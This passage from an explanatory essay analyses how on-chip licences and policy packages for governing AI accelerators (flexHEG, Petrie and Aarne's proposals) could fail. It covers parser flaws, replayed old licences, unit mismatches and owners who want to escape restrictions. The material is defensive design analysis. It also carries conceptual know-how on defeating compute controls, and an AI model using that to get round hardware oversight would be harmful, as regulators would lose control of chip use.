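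Eastland, citing unnamed sources, reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the act to the annual defence bill. Congress had not yet released or passed the final bill. The AI Overwatch Act, which would block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months, and the Match Act, which concerns chipmaking equipment, were also to go into the bill. Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track where chips are. Eastland describes the software as a tool for government audits, not as a way to enforce rules on a chip.

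The word "licence" can cause confusion here. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) describes a bill that would require a licence to export certain chips, but that licence is a government permission for a sale, not a file that the chip reads. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* describes another measure, which the Senate has passed, that would reward people who report smuggling.

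The Chip Security Act could still affect any on-chip mechanism that companies choose to build. The committee's version would require reports to the Commerce Department when a mechanism fails to confirm that nobody has diverted a chip, or when there is evidence of tampering. An amendment on file with the House Rules Committee has similar wording and would also have Commerce consult experts in firmware and hardware security. A parser flaw that made a mechanism give false answers might go unreported, although one that made it stop answering would lead to a report.

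### A fixed licence of 124 bytes

The following licence is an illustration, not part of any proposal. It is always 124 bytes long and contains a version number (4 bytes), a chip identifier (16), a nonce (32), an expiry time (8) and a signature (64). The signature covers the 60 bytes before it. The chip generates the nonce, the owner sends it to the regulator, and the regulator returns the signed licence through the owner.

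The owner can change any byte of the file before it reaches the chip, so the chip first rejects any file that isn't exactly 124 bytes long. It copies the file into memory that only its security processor can change, then checks the signature with a key it already holds. The signature is always in the same place, so the chip can check it without interpreting the other fields. The signature check could still have a flaw, as the Nintendo 3DS's did.

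Once the signature check has passed, the owner can only choose among licences that the regulator signed. The chip rejects any version it doesn't support and compares all 16 bytes of the identifier with its own. No identifier should match every chip, because a single licence with that identifier would work everywhere, like the Windows policies of 2016. The chip also compares the licence's nonce with the one it generated, then erases the stored nonce before granting any time. If the power fails between those last two steps, the owner loses the licence but can't use it twice. This protection depends on the random number generator, because an old licence would work again if the generator produced the same nonce after every restart.

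The expiry time is the easiest field to misread. Suppose the regulator counts in seconds from the start of 1970, as many computers do, so that January 1, 2027 is 1,798,761,600. If the chip reads this number as milliseconds, it gets a date in January 1970 and refuses every genuine licence. If the regulator writes milliseconds and the chip expects seconds, the licence lasts for about 57,000 years. Neither mistake involves a length field, a memory error or a bad signature. Testing the chip with one real licence would reveal the first mistake, and a maximum lifetime of, say, 30 days would catch the second.

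The chip also needs a clock that the owner can't set. Petrie and Aarne mention a secure clock or a count of cycles as options. With a count of cycles, an owner could save up time by leaving chips idle, so the regulator might also have to ask for usage reports.

### A policy package with a rule program

In a second illustration, which is closer to flexHEG, a package needs signatures from three of five organisations. Its header gives the length of each part. The rest of the package consists of a certificate chain for each signer, the signatures, a *manifest* of settings, and a program that contains the rules.

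The chip has to use the header before it can check any signature, and the owner controls every byte of the header. Each length in the header needs a maximum, and the lengths should add up to exactly the size of the file, with no gaps or overlaps. The chip then reads the certificates, starting each time from a key it already trusts. The owner can replace these certificates with malformed ones, so the faults in Trusted Firmware-A and OpenSSL are relevant here. Certificates might also give signers different powers. If one organisation may change only the limit on linked chips, the chip has to find that restriction in the certificate and enforce it. Otherwise that organisation's signature would count towards any change.

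Every signature should cover the manifest and the program together. Suppose the organisations signed them separately, and a restriction moved from the program to the manifest between the March and June versions. The owner could then combine the March manifest with the June program, neither of which contains the restriction. Every signature would be genuine, but nobody would have approved the combination.

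After the signature check, the chip parses the manifest. A new package might keep an old limit of 1,000 linked chips and add a field that lowers the limit to 100 for training. Firmware that ignored the new field would still apply the old limit during training, much as the old Windows boot managers ignored conditions they did not recognize.

The rule program needs an interpreter that gives each value the same meaning as the manifest does. Suppose a rule stops any job that uses more linked chips than the limit, but the manifest contains no limit. An interpreter that treats the missing number as zero will stop every job that links chips, while one that treats it as infinite will remove the restriction. The interpreter should instead reject the package on arrival, before it replaces the working one. The signers should also test each package on every version of the interpreter still in use, which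 would have caught CrowdStrike's mistake.

Once the rules are running, the chip has to check the owner's work against them. The policy's signature can't cover that work, because the owner creates it later. Descriptions of calculations, maps of linked chips and logs from other processors are therefore a continuing source of untrusted input, even if every policy is correctly signed.

| What the chip reads | Who controls the bytes | Authenticated yet? | What could go wrong | Similar earlier case |
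|---|---|---|---|---|
| Licence: size of the file | Owner | No | The chip accepts a short file and reads past its end | BMC update files |
| Licence: signature | Owner | During this step | The chip accepts a forgery | Nintendo 3DS |
| Licence: version and identifier | Regulator, but the owner chooses the licence | Yes | The chip accepts a format it doesn't know or another chip's licence | Windows policies, 2016 |
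| Licence: nonce | Chip and regulator, but the owner chooses the licence | Yes | The chip accepts an old licence | Old signed shims |
| Licence: expiry time | Regulator | Yes | The chip and regulator use different units | CrowdStrike |
| Package: header | Owner | No | Lengths overlap or exceed the file | BMC update files |
| Package: certificates | Owner, until the chip has checked them | No | The chip reads past a field, gets stuck or misses a limit on a signer's powers | Trusted Firmware-A, OpenSSL, Botan |
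| Package: signatures | Owner chooses which to include | During this step | The chip counts a signer twice or checks only part of the package | BMC update files |
| Package: manifest | Signers, but the owner chooses the package | Yes | The chip ignores a new restriction | Windows policies, 2016 |
| Package: rule program | Signers, but the owner chooses the package | Yes | A rule uses a value that isn't there | CrowdStrike |
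| Data that the rules examine | Owner and other chips | Not by the policy's signatures | A length, count or type is false | BootHole, LogoFAIL |

A chip could use both formats, with a short licence every few days and a package only when the rules change. The complicated package parser would then rarely receive legitimate packages, but this wouldn't reduce the danger much, because the owner could still send it malformed ones at any time.

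### What signatures and a small processor would fix

Checking the signature on every policy before parsing it would block the kind of attack that BootHole and LogoFAIL allowed. This should be practical, because a few organisations would write the policies for many chips. Licences differ from chip to chip, but a regulator could generate them automatically.

This argument is strong for the 124-byte licence, where the signature covers every field. It is weaker for flexHEG because of the data its rules examine. A designer can reduce that data by choosing simpler rules. Counting clock cycles requires almost no parsing, while deciding whether a job is reinforcement learning could require a detailed job description.

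Petrie and Aarne also argue that a separate Guarantee Processor would be easier to audit than a whole AI accelerator. It could be smaller and simpler, and its maker could publish the design without revealing the accelerator's trade secrets. Auditors could then compare the published design with scans of randomly chosen chips. This would improve on today's GPU firmware, which is mostly closed.

Their other plans would make the processor more complex. They want it to have about 1/192 of the computing power of a Blackwell chip, so that it could recheck some of the chip's calculations. They suggest that an AI language model running on site could review activity logs. They also consider adapting PyTorch, software widely used to train models, but warn that such code may have vulnerabilities because its developers did not write it for security. A processor that did all this would be difficult to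 audit, even with published source code.

They also suggest using three processors from different manufacturers and acting on the majority answer. This would help if one manufacturer had added a backdoor, but not against a parser flaw, because all three would run the same instructions and make the same mistake. Three separately written parsers would be safer, but any disagreement about a valid policy might stop the chip.

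### The owner as adversary

Unlike most PC owners, the owner of a restricted AI chip may want its protection to fail. They can try inputs on spare chips, measure what happens and accept that some chips will break. They also keep a copy of every signed file they receive.

Petrie and Aarne distinguish covert adversaries, who break the rules only if they expect to escape detection, from overt ones, who break them openly. They expect a company under domestic regulation to be covert. It might tell only a few employees about its violations, for fear of whistleblowers, although dozens of people took part in Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. A state that openly abandoned a treaty could assign thousands of experts to find flaws.

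A parser flaw would suit a covert adversary particularly well. Inspectors look for damage to the enclosure, which a malformed file doesn't cause, and attestation may not reveal the attack either. Petrie and Aarne note that a company might look for a firmware vulnerability, or buy information about one, because it could plausibly deny it if caught. Surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers would still make cheating riskier for a company, but they would hardly deter a state that had decided to break a treaty openly.

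Old signed files are a problem even without a parser flaw. Suppose version 6 of a policy allows 1,000 linked chips and version 7 allows 100. A chip that has installed version 7 can reject version 6 from then on if it stores the version number in a counter that only goes up, but a chip that has never received version 7 will still accept version 6. A licence that requires a minimum policy version solves this, because the owner must install version 7 to get more running time. If licences last three months, an owner could still delay the update for three months.

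The 124-byte licence has no field for a minimum version. Adding a four-byte field would make it 128 bytes long, and chips that accept only 124 bytes would reject it. The main practical drawback of a fixed format is that the designer must either include such a field from the start or be able to update every chip before the new licences arrive.

### One flaw in every chip

Petrie and Aarne say that a flexHEG system need not resist every attack if breaking the rules costs more than it is worth. This argument applies better to physical attacks than to parser flaws. If opening and altering a chip costs $2,000, altering 100,000 chips costs $200 million, and some will probably break. Finding a parser flaw might cost several million dollars, but using it on each additional chip could cost almost nothing. These figures are illustrative, but they show why a single software flaw can be a serious threat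 even when physical security is adequate.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) contrasts flexHEG's single Guarantee Processor with Petrie's thousands of security blocks. It describes the single processor as easier to protect physically but a single point of failure. Thousands of blocks make physical attacks harder, because the attacker has to defeat most of them without damaging the chip. But if the blocks are identical, any mistake in the signature check is present in all of them, and the manufacturer can't repair it because the check is built into the circuit.

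Petrie therefore recommends putting several types of block on each chip, some using different cryptographic algorithms and some using no cryptography. An attacker who found a flaw in one type would still have to defeat the others. However, the chip works only if every type accepts the regulator's genuine licences, so adding types makes a mistaken shutdown more likely. If each of four types independently had a 2% chance of a fault that made it reject genuine licences, the chance of at least one such fault would be 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%.

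With flexHEG, a flaw in one chip could also affect others. Petrie and Aarne propose linking chips by sharing encryption keys among them, and acknowledge that a compromised device could use those keys to imitate others. It could then send false logs to the parsers of the chips it works with.

Repairs can be slow because the owner may not want them and the chip may have to read them with the faulty code. Petrie warns that one signed firmware release with a vulnerability could remain usable indefinitely on chips last updated before that release, because those chips reject only older versions. Once the manufacturer has fixed the flaw, each chip has to install the fix and raise the minimum version it accepts. If an attacker already controls the Guarantee Processor, the processor might ignore the new minimum.

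A chip can avoid part of this problem by keeping the update check separate from the policy parser. Its boot ROM could check updates in a fixed format and install them before the policy parser starts. A faulty policy could then crash the parser without blocking the repair. The owner could still decline to install the update, so the ROM or another protected circuit should also check the licence and its minimum version. Any flaw in the ROM would be permanent, which is a good reason to limit it to simple, fixed formats.

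### Lifting a restriction and disabling a chip

Similar mistakes can either let a chip do something forbidden or stop it from doing permitted work.

| Where the mistake is | How it could lift a restriction | How it could disable chips |
|---|---|---|
| Expiry time | The chip reads a date thousands of years away | The chip reads a date in 1970 |
| Missing limit | The chip treats the limit as infinite | The chip treats the limit as zero |
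| Update rules | Too few signatures are enough | No possible set of signatures is enough |
| Signing keys | A thief uses them to sign licences | Someone destroys every copy |

These failures benefit different people. The owner gains if a restriction disappears and has no reason to report it, so the failure may go unnoticed for months. A competitor, a hostile state or a criminal demanding payment could gain if chips stop working, but the owner will complain within minutes. Petrie and Aarne mention obvious sabotage and subtle errors that slow down another country's AI development. A mistake by the signers could also stop every chip at once.

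If a chip stops whenever it can't read a policy, the restriction is protected, but a saboteur could stop chips by sending a damaged file. Running without restrictions would be worse, since the owner could damage the file on purpose to escape them. The best general rule is probably to treat an unreadable file as if it had never arrived. The chip would keep its current policy and licence until the licence ran out, so neither an owner nor a saboteur would gain anything by sending an unreadable file. This works only if the chip fully checks the new file before deleting the old one.

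The chip then needs a rule for when its licence expires, and in Petrie's designs it stops. To keep chips running if they lose contact with the regulator, he suggests licences that last for days and emergency deliveries by satellite or on a storage device. He also recommends keeping backups of the signing keys in several places. Longer licences allow more time for repairs but also mean it takes longer to stop a dangerous use.

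Petrie and Aarne also discuss a permanent minimum policy under which the chip would always run, but more slowly. This would protect owners from a total shutdown and might make the system easier for states to accept. But they point out that nobody could repair a security flaw in it without the owners' cooperation. A fixed speed reduction set in hardware would need no file and would be much less likely to contain such a flaw than a permanent rule program.

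Some flexHEG designs would destroy a chip if someone opened its enclosure. Petrie and colleagues keep that mechanism separate from the Guarantee Processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. With this separation, a misread policy could stop a chip, but the manufacturer might still be able to repair it.

Gradual release limits the damage from honest mistakes, as CrowdStrike learned, but it conflicts with one purpose of these systems. A regulator that discovered a dangerous use of AI might want to restrict every chip within hours. To prepare, it could test an emergency policy on a few chips and then store it on all of them. In an emergency, it would only need to send a short signed instruction to switch to that policy, and the chips would not have to parse new rules.
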